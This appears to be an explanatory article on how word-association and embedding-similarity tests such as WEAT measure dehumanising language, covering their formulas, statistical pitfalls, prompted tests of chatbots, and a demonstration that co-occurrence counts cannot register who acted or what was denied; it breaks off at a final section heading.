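# Why word-association and embedding-similarity tests miss who did what, what was denied and what was left out

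## What the tests compute and what counts as dehumanising language

Dehumanising language depicts people as not human, or as less than fully human. In the best-known cases, Nazi propagandists called Jews rats and lice, and Hutu propagandists in Rwanda called Tutsis snakes and cockroaches. A historian can find such passages by reading, but nobody can read thirty years of a newspaper or everything a chatbot writes, so researchers also use automatic scores. These tests turn language into lists of numbers and compare the lists. A word-association test measures how close a group's name is to words such as "vermin". A sentence-similarity test measures how close a whole sentence is to one that people have already judged dehumanising.

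### From words to numbers

A word embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word and that a program learns from the words appearing near it in a body of text. Word2vec, a widely used program of this kind, adjusts each word's numbers, usually a hundred or more, until they predict well which other words appear within a set distance. Two words that appear within that distance of each other co-occur. Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020) set the distance at ten words in *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*. Words that co-occur with similar words end up with similar vectors, even if they never appear in the same sentence. "Tuesday" and "Thursday", for example, have similar vectors because people write much the same things around both.

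To compare two vectors, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, a score from -1 to 1 for how nearly the two point the same way. For vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| × |v|)

where |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Take (3, 4) and (4, 3). The products add up to 24, each vector has length 5, and the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Between (3, 4) and (4, -3) it is 0, and between (3, 4) and (-3, -4) it is -1.

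To test for vermin language, Mendelsohn and colleagues averaged the vectors of "vermin", "rats", "cockroaches", "termites" and several other pest words, weighting frequent words more heavily, and took the cosine between that average and the vector of each group label. A higher cosine counts as a closer association. They left out the singulars "mouse" and "flea" because word2vec gives each spelling a single vector, and other senses of those two words were more frequent in their newspaper text. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses the same idea to compare how close two sets of words, such as the names of two groups, are to two sets of attribute words.

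A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole sentence or passage. The simplest method averages the vectors of the words in it. Newer methods use a neural network trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, so "The train was late" and "The train did not arrive on time" should have a high cosine similarity. Each sentence vector represents one piece of text. A word2vec vector instead summarises every use of a word in a body of text, so a score built on it describes the whole body rather than any particular sentence.

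### Definitions and components

Scholars agree on little about dehumanisation beyond a minimal definition, which the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner gave in 2021. She defined it as happening when "people are depicted, regarded, or treated as not human or less human". Bender (2024), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of ‘AI’*, starts from this definition and distinguishes the state of mind of someone who fails to perceive another person as fully human, the acts that express this state of mind or assert that the person is not fully human, and the experience of the people dehumanised. Writing is one such act, so a text shows how its writer depicts people, but we need other evidence to know what the writer privately thinks or what readers go on to do. Philosophers also disagree about which aspect of dehumanisation is central. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization*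 (2025), some hold that to dehumanise people is to harm their humanity, some that it is to think of them as less than human, and others combine the two.

The thin definition leaves open what the victims lose. Haslam, in *Dehumanization* (2006), proposed two answers. In the animalistic form, people deny others what separates humans from animals, such as civility, refinement, moral sensibility and higher cognition. The typical feeling is disgust or contempt, and the typical language likens the victims to lower animals such as apes or vermin. In the mechanistic form, people deny others what belongs to human nature, whether or not animals share it, such as warmth, emotion, agency and depth. The victims then resemble objects or automata, and the typical feeling is indifference. Haslam's evidence for separating the two forms came from studies in which people rated personality traits as "uniquely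 human" and as "part of human nature". Across traits, the two ratings were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated. A writer can combine the two forms. But an official who calls detainees "units" to process by Friday uses the mechanistic form without an insult, and a list of pest words would miss it because such a list targets only the animalistic form.

A program cannot directly count denials of humanity, so researchers break the concept into components and look for signs of each in the wording. Mendelsohn and colleagues measured four of these components in the *New York Times*.

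Negative evaluation is the broadest. They estimated it partly by averaging the pleasantness of the words around a group's name, using a lexicon of 20,000 words rated by people. For denial of agency, the failure to credit people with control over their own actions and decisions, they used a lexicon of verbs. For example, "X searched for Y" gives X high agency, while "X waited for Y" gives X low agency. For moral disgust, they took the cosine between the vector for the group's label and an average vector for words such as "sin" and "pervert". The fourth measure, for likening people to vermin, used the method above. They also describe a denial of inner life, the habitual neglect of someone's experiences and feelings, but don't measure it separately. Nor do they separately measure likening people to objects or machines, which is central to Haslam's mechanistic form.

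Mendelsohn and colleagues point out that "A violently attacked B" contains unpleasant words, although the writer may well sympathise with B. They therefore added a second lexicon, which estimates the writer's attitude to the subject and object of each verb. For "attack", it scores that attitude as -0.6 towards the attacker and 0.23 towards the victim.

### The dispute over animal comparisons

Psychologists dispute whether likening a group to animals shows that anyone sees its members as less than human. In *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, Over notes that people also liken those they admire to animals, as with Richard the Lionheart, and even themselves, as American revolutionaries did with the rattlesnake on their flag. Propagandists who call their victims lice also call them traitors and swindlers, words that make sense only when applied to humans. Over also points out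 that a laboratory rat can learn to associate a grey square with food without thinking that the square resembles food or trying to eat it. Similarly, a score that associates a group with apes does not by itself show that anyone believes the group is ape-like.

Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, replied that Over was attacking a straw man. They argued that dehumanisation is a matter of degree, and that no psychological theory of it requires anyone to believe the victims are literally animals. Vaes, Dapor and colleagues (2026), in *A Process Account of Dehumanization*, keep that position but concede to Over that one common kind of measure has an important weakness. In these measures, people see a list of human traits and choose which ones apply to a group. The lists tend to leave out human vices like jealousy and dishonesty, so a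 low score may only mean that people dislike the group. The problem is widespread in related research on whether people credit outsiders with fewer uniquely human emotions. Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?*, found that in 79.6% of 152 such studies the uniquely human emotions were also the kinder ones.

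*Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (Enock and Over, 2023) reports the nearest thing to a direct test on language. In the first of its two experiments, 208 people read voters' remarks about two fictional political parties. The remarks about one party included words such as "rats" and "cockroaches", while those about the other were similar but had no animal words. Readers endorsed more harm to the party described with animal words and thought worse of its members' character, but they credited members of both parties with uniquely human qualities to the same extent. This counts against the view that animal slurs work by making readers deny such qualities. The harms were mild, such as signing a petition to dissolve the party, and the result may not apply to propaganda before a massacre. Phillips defends the concept of dehumanisation by distinguishing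 a descriptive sense of "human" from a normative one. People may know that their victims belong to the species and still regard them as subhuman in the normative sense.

This dispute has limited bearing on the analysis of texts, because the thin definition requires only that a text depict people as not human. Someone who writes that a group of people are vermin has done so, whichever side is right about the minds of writers and readers. The sentence alone does not show that anybody believes it.

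### Six sentences

Six invented sentences about an invented people, the Lowlanders, isolate the features of language at issue.

- (a) "Lowlanders are vermin."
- (b) "Lowlanders are not vermin."
- (c) "The senator called Lowlanders vermin, and was wrong."
- (d) "Lowlanders attacked townspeople."
- (e) "Townspeople attacked Lowlanders."
- (f) "Lowlanders were removed."

Predication means saying something about someone, as the writer of (a) does by saying that the Lowlanders "are vermin". The sentence "Lowlanders sell vermin traps" contains both "Lowlanders" and "vermin" but predicates nothing degrading of anyone. Sentences (a) and (b) are a minimal pair, which means they differ in only one feature, here the word "not". Sentence (c) still contains the degrading predication, but the writer attributes it to the senator and rejects it. Linguists use "stance" to mean whether a writer endorses, reports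 or rejects what a sentence says.

Sentences (d) and (e) contain the same three words, but the Lowlanders are the agent (the one who performs the action) in (d) and the patient (the one to whom it is done) in (e). The verb lexicons that Mendelsohn and colleagues used give the Lowlanders in (d) a low score for evaluation and a high score for agency. Even a short sentence can therefore be dehumanising on one component and not on another, so a claim that a text dehumanises a group ought to specify the component.

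Sentence (f) has a patient and no agent. The reader does not learn who removed the Lowlanders or where they went. "Soldiers drove Lowlanders from their homes" could report the same event with a different framing. Framing means presenting a matter so that some aspects stand out more than others, through word choice, grammar, and what is included or left out.

### Five kinds of claim

Someone who says that a newspaper, or a language model, "dehumanises Lowlanders" may be asserting any of five things.

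1. The group's name keeps certain company. "Lowlanders" turns up near "vermin", or among the sort of words that surround "vermin", more than the names of other groups do. This concerns a pattern over many sentences, and no single sentence makes it true or false.
2. The text contains a statement that degrades the group. Sentence (a) is one. Sentence (b) is the denial of one.
3. The text casts the group in certain roles. A lone instance of (d) may be accurate reporting, so the claim usually needs a pattern, such as Lowlanders who appear only as attackers or only as people to whom things happen.
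4. The author endorses the degrading statement. This is true of (a), taken at face value, and false of (c). It also requires a decision about who the author is. Mendelsohn and colleagues counted quotations and opinion pieces as part of the newspaper's own voice, on the ground that a newspaper chooses whom to quote.
5. The text withholds from the group something that it gives to others, such as names, reasons, grief or a chance to speak. Sentence (f) gives the Lowlanders none of these, but only a comparison with how the same writer treats townspeople would show that anything was withheld.

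One of these can hold without the others. A file of removal orders might support the fifth claim on every page without containing a degrading statement. A history of anti-Lowlander propaganda would be full of such statements, quoted without endorsement.

### A model's vectors and a model's text

Researchers can test a language model in two ways. If they have access to its internal vectors for words and longer stretches of text, they can compute cosines between them, as with any other embedding. They can also collect and examine the text the model generates.

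Two schemes from May 2026 take the second route. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* defines the pattern as text that portrays a protected group as something subhuman: an animal, vermin, a disease, an object or a monster. It gives most of these categories one example that fits the pattern and one that does not. "Rats spread disease" does not fit, because it mentions vermin but no group of people. *StereoTales* counts the harmful associations with social groups that models produce in different languages, using human ratings of how harmful each association is.

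A finding about a model's vectors does not by itself show what the model will write. A model could have similar vectors for "Lowlanders" and "vermin" and never write sentence (a), or it could write the sentence on request whatever the cosine. Choosing what to test also doesn't determine the method, since a researcher can either run a model's answers through a sentence-similarity test or read them for who said what about whom.

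## How to run a word-association test and read its score

WEAT gives an effect size and a p-value, so its output looks like the result of a psychology experiment. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) modelled it on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. In the IAT, people sort words into categories by pressing keys, and they tend to respond faster when two categories that they associate share a key. WEAT uses the cosine similarity of word vectors in place of reaction time.

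### Four word lists and three formulas

The researcher first chooses two sets of target words, X and Y, of equal size. For a test on the Lowlanders, X might hold Lowlander surnames and Y the surnames of townspeople. The researcher then chooses two sets of attribute words, A and B. To test for an association with vermin, A would hold words such as "rats" and "lice".

The choice of B matters as much as the choice of A, because the score measures the contrast between them. If B holds "neighbour" and "citizen", a high score means that Lowlander names lie nearer to the pest words than to the words for people, relative to the other names. With "horse" and "eagle" in B instead, the score contrasts despised animals with admired ones, so a newspaper that likened Lowlanders to animals of every kind might score zero.

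For each target word w, the researcher computes

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive s means that w lies closer to the pest words than to the words in B. The effect size d compares the two groups:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y)

The p-value comes from a permutation test. The researcher adds up s over X, subtracts the sum over Y, and calls the result S. Then the researcher pools all the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and recalculates S for each split:

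p = share of splits whose S is greater than the S of the real split

If the group made no difference to s, the real split would be no likelier than any other to come out on top.

### A worked example

Suppose two Lowlander names have s values of 0.30 and 0.20, and two townspeople's names have 0.05 and -0.05. The group means are 0.25 and 0, so the difference is 0.25. The four values together have a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.135. Dividing the difference by this standard deviation gives a d of about 1.86. This is the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by four. Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by three, gives 1.61 for the same data, so a write-up should name the version used.

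A d of 1.86 is far above the 0.8 that psychologists conventionally call large, but d can never exceed 2 when the sets are equal in size and the standard deviation uses the population formula. The gap between the group means adds to the spread of the pooled values, so the standard deviation is always at least half the gap.

The p-value is less impressive. Four names allow only six equal splits:

| Values placed in X | S |
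|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.20 (the real split) | 0.50 |
| 0.30 and 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 and -0.05 | 0.00 |
| 0.20 and 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 0.20 and -0.05 | -0.20 |
| 0.05 and -0.05 | -0.50 |

No split scores higher than the real one, and the published formula counts only splits that do, so it gives p = 0. That can't be right for four words. The usual remedy is to count the real split as well, which gives 1/6, or about 0.17, the lowest p possible with four names. Three names per group allow 20 splits and a minimum p of 0.05. Eight per group allow 12,870 splits.

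If every s is divided by ten, the difference in means falls to 0.025 and the standard deviation falls by the same factor, so d is still 1.86. Subtracting 0.40 from every original s gives -0.10 and -0.20 for the Lowlanders and -0.35 and -0.45 for the townspeople. The value of d is still 1.86, although every name now lies closer to the words in B than to the pest words. So d measures how cleanly the two sets of names separate, but not how strong the association with vermin is, or even whether there is one.

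### Looking beneath the effect size

Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, address this problem by reporting results at three levels. Level 1 is the ordinary d. Level 2 gives a separate effect size for each group, which shows whether that group's names lie closer to A or to B. Its p-value comes from reshuffling the attribute words instead of the names. Level 3 lists the four mean cosines (X with A, X with B, Y with A, Y with B) and their standard deviations. Each group can lean significantly towards A, towards B or towards neither, so there are nine possible patterns.

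Wolfe and colleagues reran the ten tests from the 2017 paper. Four of the results show how much information d can leave out. An asterisk marks a significant result.

| Targets and attributes | d | First group alone | Second group alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments and weapons; pleasant and unpleasant | 1.53* | 1.15* | -0.59* |
| Young and old people's names; pleasant and unpleasant | 1.21* | 1.09* | 0.94* |
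| European American and African American names; pleasant and unpleasant | 1.40* | 0.46 | -0.31 |
| Maths and arts; male and female | 1.05* | 0.38 | -0.33 |

Only the first row fits the way people usually describe a WEAT result, with one group on each side. Old people's names also lean towards the pleasant words, but less than young people's names do. In the maths and arts test, the mean cosines to male and female words differ by only 0.01 for each subject. None of the tests of social bias showed the two-sided pattern. The biases may still be real, since a Level 2 test on short word lists can easily miss a modest effect. But a claim like "the corpus associates Lowlanders with vermin" needs a Level 2 result to support it.

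Trends in d need the same caution. In vectors trained on books from successive decades, Wolfe and colleagues found that d for maths and arts fell to 0.07 around 1960 and rose to 1.25 in the 1990s. At Level 2, neither subject leaned significantly towards either gender in any decade from the 1940s onwards, so the rise alone doesn't show that a stereotype had returned.

### Evidence that the scores track something real

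Caliskan and colleagues used vectors that other researchers had trained on 840 billion words of web text with GloVe, a program similar in purpose to word2vec. They took their word lists from published studies and reproduced every human association they tested. Flowers scored as more pleasant than insects, with a d of 1.50, compared with 1.35 for 32 people who took the IAT. European American names scored as more pleasant than African American names, with a d of 1.41, compared with 1.17 in people. A related score for single words, applied to 50 occupations, correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each.

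Caliskan and colleagues warn that these effect sizes don't mean the same thing as those in the human studies, because the "subjects" are words. The researchers chose associations that psychologists had already found in people, so the results show that WEAT can detect a known association, but not how often it produces one where none exists.

Someone analysing a newspaper also needs to know whether readers would notice the associations the score measures. *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* (2025) reports an experiment on this question. The researchers searched German news articles for pairs of sentences that link Italians to an emotion only indirectly. For example, one sentence might mention an Italian actor, and the other might praise an actor's admirable performance. They assembled 347 pairs that linked Italians with admiration, 347 that linked them with fear, and 347 that linked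 them with neither. They found too few fear sentences about Italians, so they took some about Spaniards and changed the nationality.

They then deleted all other mentions of Italians from the collection, inserted one set of pairs at a time, and trained new vectors 100 times for each set. The median scores fell in the expected order, with fear at one end and admiration at the other, though the admiration and neutral runs overlapped. Finally, 1,937 people each read 25 pairs from one set and rated how the sentences portrayed Italians.

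The ratings mostly followed the scores. The set people read accounted for about 20% of the variation in how positive they found the portrayal, 21% for admiration and 16% for fear. Contrary to one prediction, the admiration sentences did not make the portrayal seem less frightening than the neutral ones did.

This is good evidence that such a score can match an overall impression. But it covers one fairly uncontroversial group and three broad levels of association, so it can't show whether small differences in score matter to readers. Readers may also have responded to the general mood of the sentences, since half of them were about admirable or frightening things and did not mention Italians. And the researchers did not vary who acted or what a sentence denied, which a score built on co-occurrence is likely to miss.

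### Word lists, word frequency and repeat runs

The choice of words can decide the result. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved that with one word in each set, d is always 2 or -2, whatever the words are. When they compared "dog" with "cat" on "womanly" and "manly", the difference in s was only 0.001, but d was still 2. They also found that "door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "woman" and "man". Their table gives both results a p-value of 0.0, again because of the strict "greater than". Two words allow only two splits, so the lowest sensible p is 1/2.

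Longer lists remove the forced result, and Wolfe and colleagues require at least eight words per set, but the choice of words still influences the score. One useful check is to rerun the test with each word left out in turn, and again with a list someone else has drawn up.

Word frequency causes a less visible distortion. Word2vec and GloVe fit their vectors so that the dot product of two words (the top line of the cosine formula) reflects how strongly the words co-occur. The cosine then divides by the vectors' lengths, which vary with how common each word is. Suppose a Lowlander name has a vector of length 5 and a dot product of 3 with both "vermin" and "citizen". If the vectors for those two words have lengths 4 and 5, the cosines are 0.15 and 0.12. The name scores closer to "vermin" even though it co-occurs equally strongly with both words.

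Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that a name tied equally to two attribute words has equal cosine similarity to both only if those words are equally frequent. The proof assumes word vectors that reproduce the co-occurrence statistics perfectly, but real vectors only approximate them. The problem is often small in tests of gender, because pairs like "man" and "woman" are about equally common. It is a much greater risk in a test that compares "vermin" and "lice" with "people" and "citizen", because those words differ more in frequency.

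How often the group's names appear also affects the score. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, computed WEAT scores for 214 US metropolitan areas from 1.12 billion tweets. A higher score meant that Black names lay closer to unpleasant words. The scores correlated significantly with five regional measures, including residents' IAT results (0.23) and racial resentment in surveys (-0.19). Some of the correlations had unexpected signs. For example, areas with more racial resentment had less biased tweets by this measure.

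Then they controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to White ones. All five relationships shrank or stayed weak, and none remained significant. The link with IAT results fell to 0.06. They explain that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and that word vectors tend to group rare words together. Where few Black Americans live, Black names are rare in local tweets, so their vectors end up closer to those of the unpleasant words, whatever people there write about Black Americans.

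A test for dehumanisation could fail in the same way. A small minority's names are usually rarer than the majority's, and many words for pests are also rare. The remedy is to add control names that are as rare as the minority's but carry no stigma. If those names also lie close to "vermin", rarity is the more likely explanation.

Training a word embedding also involves chance, because the program starts from random numbers. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained vectors 32 times for each combination of two programs and three bodies of text. Gender scores for most words were acceptably stable from run to run. In one set of runs, about 0.01% of 10,000 common words had poor reliability, compared with 0.1% of the full vocabulary, so the risk is greater for rare words.

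Du and colleagues also compared three formulas for scoring the same vectors and found that they generally agreed poorly. How well a list worked could also depend on the body of text, as the maths words gave consistent scores on a science forum but inconsistent ones on a history forum. Stable scores across runs don't rule out the frequency problem, because an artefact can recur in every run.

### Sentence templates, contexts and prompts

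Newer language models give a word a different vector in each sentence, so the researcher has to choose the sentences. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), from 2019, puts each word into a neutral sentence such as "This is a Lowlander", takes the vector of the whole sentence, and applies the WEAT formulas. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) calls these sentences "bleached templates" because they add as little meaning as possible.

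Even so, the wording around a word can change the result. Wolfe and colleagues tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and text in the same vector space, on pictures of White and Black people. d was 1.05 in favour of White people without a prompt around the attribute words, and -1.20 with one. At Level 2, both groups leaned towards the unpleasant words in both tests, and the prompt changed only which group leaned further.

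The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), from 2021, uses many contexts instead of one template. The researcher draws sentences that contain each word, computes an effect size for each draw, and combines them with a random-effects model, a method from medical meta-analysis that allows the true effect to differ between contexts. The spread of effect sizes matters because an average near zero could mean either that no context links Lowlanders with vermin, or that some do so strongly and others do the reverse.

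*Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) notes that contextual vectors are often anisotropic, meaning that they crowd into a narrow range of directions, and that this makes cosine similarity less reliable, which affects both tests. Even when nearly every cosine lies between 0.95 and 0.97, d can be large because it rescales the small differences between them. The Level 3 means make such a narrow range easy to see.

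The companies behind many chatbots do not release their models' internal vectors. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts the test into a prompt. The model receives a shuffled list of words and must write one of two group labels after each. For the Lowlanders, the labels might be "Lowlander" and "townsperson", and the list might mix "vermin" and "swarm" with "neighbour" and "guest". The score runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means no bias.

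The two ways of calculating the score can give different results. Suppose the list has seven pest words and seven human words, and the model gives "Lowlander" to three of the pest words and "townsperson" to six of the human words. Dividing by the number of words in each group gives 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. Bai and colleagues do this in their worked example, but their printed formula divides by the number of words each label received. "Lowlander" received four words and "townsperson" ten, so the score is 3/4 + 6/10 − 1, or 0.35. If the model gives every word the same label, the first method yields 0 and the second is undefined because it divides by zero.

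Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4, and found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one reply, GPT-4 wrote "black" after all eight negative words and "white" after all eight positive ones, although it had shown little or no bias on standard benchmarks. The prompted scores correlated only moderately with embedding scores, at 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 when averaged by stereotype. The embedding scores came from separate OpenAI models because GPT-4's vectors were unavailable.

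The prompt forces a choice, which affects what the score can mean. *Could you be wrong* (2025) gives an example in which a follow-up question led ChatGPT to describe the task as a request for stereotypical answers. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) directly measured the effect of forcing a choice, using Chilean surnames. When GPT-5.4 Mini had to distribute 100 points between high- and low-status schools and universities, it gave the high-status ones 40.8 more points for elite surnames than for common ones. When it was allowed to answer that a surname was not enough information, it always did.

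A model's score can also depend on whether it reasons before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) compared models that answered at once with models that first worked through intermediate steps. With the intermediate steps, the average score fell from 0.589 to 0.181 for Claude Opus 4.1 but barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.519 to 0.491). A write-up should therefore state the model's settings along with its score.

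### Whether the scores predict what a model does

In 2021, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared embedding scores with bias in practical tasks across hundreds of trained models. According to Abdullah X, they found no correlation that held reliably across settings.

Prompted scores predicted decisions better in the study by Bai and colleagues. They had GPT-4 complete the word task and then make a related decision, such as which of two people should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotypical decision by about 2.7. But both tasks were in the same prompt and used matching content, which makes a link more likely.

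Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) found in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* that seven models mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". When the models had to give a medical appointment to one of two patients, several favoured transgender patients for HIV tests and mental health care, while most favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology. A single association score could not have predicted both results. Hirsch and colleagues also acknowledge that their word test does not account for negation or context.

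Abdullah X found almost no relationship between a model's association of elite surnames with status and the surname's effect on its decisions. Eight models scored applicants whose records were identical except for the surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, at 62.1 points, yet its scores for elite and common surnames differed by only 0.01 points. Across the models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.201 (p = 0.633). With only eight models, this estimate is very imprecise, and a standard 95% interval would run from about -0.6 to 0.8. But in five of the models, the surname's effect on decisions was too small to matter by a threshold set in advance.

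These results may differ because the model had more information to use in some tests than in others. The applicants' records contained relevant evidence, while the workshop question offered little besides names. Hirsch and colleagues also found, within a single experiment, that adding symptoms to the patients' profiles reduced the bias without removing it. If this explanation is right, associations should matter most in open-ended requests, such as a story about a Lowlander, where nothing in the prompt determines how to portray the character. None of the three studies tested this, because they measured choices and ratings rather than free writing.

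## What co-occurrence counts discard: who acted and what was denied

The word vectors behind a WEAT score come from counts of how often words appear near each other. The counts for "Lowlanders attacked townspeople" and "Townspeople attacked Lowlanders" are identical, so nothing computed from them can show who attacked whom. Each time a writer denies that Lowlanders are vermin, the two words also co-occur once more, and the measured association grows.

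Both limits apply to word2vec, GloVe and other programs that give each word one fixed vector, called a static vector. The proofs below do not cover newer models, in which a word's vector changes with the sentence.

### How a window turns text into counts

The program pairs each word in the text with every other word up to L places before or after it. It counts the pairs in a table with a row for each word and a column for each neighbour, or context. The window is symmetric, so left and right neighbours count the same. Many programs give nearer neighbours more weight. Word2vec does this by picking a random window size from 1 to L for each word. When L is ten, it always counts adjacent words but counts words two places away only nine times in ten.

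Sentences (d) and (e) each contain three pairs of words:

| Pair | Distance in (d) | Distance in (e) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowlanders, attacked | 1 | 1 |
| attacked, townspeople | 1 | 1 |
| Lowlanders, townspeople | 2 | 2 |

The counts match because reversing a sentence of n words moves the word at position i to position n + 1 − i, which leaves the distance between any two words unchanged. So a sentence and its mirror image add the same amounts to the same cells, whatever the window size and however the program weights distance. If an archive held a thousand copies of (d) and we replaced them all with (e), it would contain a thousand reports of attacks on Lowlanders instead of attacks by them, but the table would not change.

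This is exact when the mirror image is a whole sentence and the program does not count pairs across sentence boundaries. In longer sentences it is approximate. In "Lowlanders attacked townspeople near the mill", "mill" is five places from "Lowlanders" and three from "townspeople". Swapping the two names swaps those distances. An unweighted ten-word window still gives identical counts, because every pair falls inside it in both versions, but a four-word window pairs "mill" only with the second name. Even then, the difference can't be used to tell who attacked, because "Near the mill, Lowlanders attacked townspeople" describes the same event with the attackers closer to the mill.

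The passive form of (d) is "Townspeople were attacked by Lowlanders". Researchers often delete function words such as "were" and "by" before counting, and word2vec has an option that randomly drops many occurrences of very common words. Without those two words, the passive becomes "townspeople attacked Lowlanders", which is sentence (e). Its counts match those of (d), which has the same meaning as the passive, but also those of (e), which has the opposite meaning. Sentence (f), "Lowlanders were removed", shrinks to "Lowlanders removed", which could also begin a sentence about something Lowlanders took away.

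### From counts to vectors

Raw counts mostly reflect how common words are, so researchers usually convert them to pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words co-occur than chance predicts:

PMI(w, c) = log [ #(w, c) × N / (#(w) × #(c)) ]

Here #(w, c) is the number of times w and c co-occur, #(w) and #(c) are their row and column totals, and N is the total number of pairs. A PMI of zero means the words co-occur exactly as often as they would by chance. With base-2 logarithms, PMI is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the ratio.

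Word2vec never builds this table. In its popular skip-gram version, it takes each real pair from the text, draws k random contexts to serve as fakes, and adjusts the vectors so that real pairs have high dot products and fake ones have low dot products. Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014) that this amounts to compressing a PMI table. They collected everything in the training goal that concerns one pair. With x for the dot product of the word's vector and the context's vector, the program tries to maximise

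#(w, c) × log σ(x) + k × (#(w) × #(c) / N) × log σ(−x)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The first term rewards a high x for each real occurrence of the pair, and the second penalises it for each fake occurrence that chance would produce. Setting the derivative to zero gives

e^x = #(w, c) × N / (k × #(w) × #(c)), so x = PMI(w, c) − log k

The ideal dot product is therefore the PMI minus a constant. Factorising a table means finding two smaller tables that multiply to give it. Here, the smaller tables hold the word vectors and the context vectors.

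The dot products can reach these ideal values only if the vectors are long enough, and in practice they are not. Levy and Goldberg found that, with k = 5 on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, the training objective fell 39.3% short of its optimum with 100 numbers per vector and 7.13% short with 1,000. So real vectors only approximate PMI, more closely for frequent pairs.

The limit on roles does not depend on how good the approximation is. The training goal depends on the text only through the counts, so an archive full of (d) and an archive full of (e) give the program the same task at any vector length. Two training runs may still differ by chance, but those differences carry no information about who attacked. The limit also applies to other programs, such as GloVe, which fits the logarithms of the counts instead of PMI (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014, *GloVe*). Karkada, Korchinski and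 colleagues (2026) state in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that word2vec, GloVe and the older Latent Semantic Analysis all learn exclusively from how often pairs of words co-occur.

### A denial counts as an association

Suppose a body of text yields a million word-context pairs. The row totals are 2,000 for "Lowlanders" and 500 for "vermin", and the two words co-occur once. We would expect 2,000 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 1 co-occurrence by chance, so the PMI is zero. Suppose we then add seven copies of either (a), "Lowlanders are vermin", or (b), "Lowlanders are not vermin".

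| | Before | With seven of (a) | With seven of (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lowlanders" with "vermin" | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Row total for "Lowlanders" | 2,000 | 2,014 | 2,021 |
| Row total for "vermin" | 500 | 514 | 521 |
| All pairs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,042 | 1,000,084 |
| PMI in bits | 0 | 2.95 | 2.93 |

Each word in (a) has two neighbours, so each copy adds two to both row totals and six to the number of pairs. Each word in (b) has three neighbours, so each copy adds three to both row totals and twelve to the number of pairs. In both cases, the words go from co-occurring as often as chance predicts to more than seven times as often. A newspaper could therefore raise its own score by running a weekly column against anti-Lowlander propaganda.

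The remaining gap of 0.02 bits arises because (b) is one word longer, not because it contains a denial. Seven copies of "Lowlanders are truly vermin" would also give 2.93. If the researcher deletes function words, including "not", (a) and (b) become the same two words and both give 2.97.

One might hope that the table records the denial elsewhere, since (b) also adds to the counts for "not" with "Lowlanders" and "not" with "vermin". But a denial involves at least three words, and the table holds only pairs. These two small bodies of text show what goes missing:

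| First text | Second text |
|---|---|
| Lowlanders are not vermin. | Lowlanders are truly vermin. |
| Lowlanders are truly guests. | Lowlanders are not guests. |
| Townspeople are truly vermin. | Townspeople are not vermin. |
| Townspeople are not guests. | Townspeople are truly guests. |

The first text degrades the townspeople and the second degrades the Lowlanders. In both, "Lowlanders" appears once each with "vermin", "guests", "truly" and "not", and twice with "are", while "not" appears once with "vermin". Every other pair of words also matches in count, distance and order. Any score computed from word pairs is therefore the same for both texts and can't show which group the writer called vermin.

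PMI describes one cell of the table, whereas WEAT takes the cosine between two word vectors, which depends on all the neighbours the two words share. So a rise of 2.93 bits in PMI does not imply any particular change in a WEAT score, and seven sentences might barely affect the score. The added sentences still give the two words more shared neighbours, and only (b) makes "not" one of them.

Wang, Xue and Greenwald (2019), in *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?*, illustrate the problem with "This rose is not beautiful at all", which disparages a flower but pairs it with a pleasant word. For sentences that contain both a target word and an attribute word, they replaced the association measure with a sentiment classifier that rated the whole sentence as positive, neutral or negative. They kept WEAT for the remaining sentences. This helps only as far as the classifier handles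 negation, and its ratings don't separate dehumanising sentences from other negative ones.

### Traces of roles in nearby words

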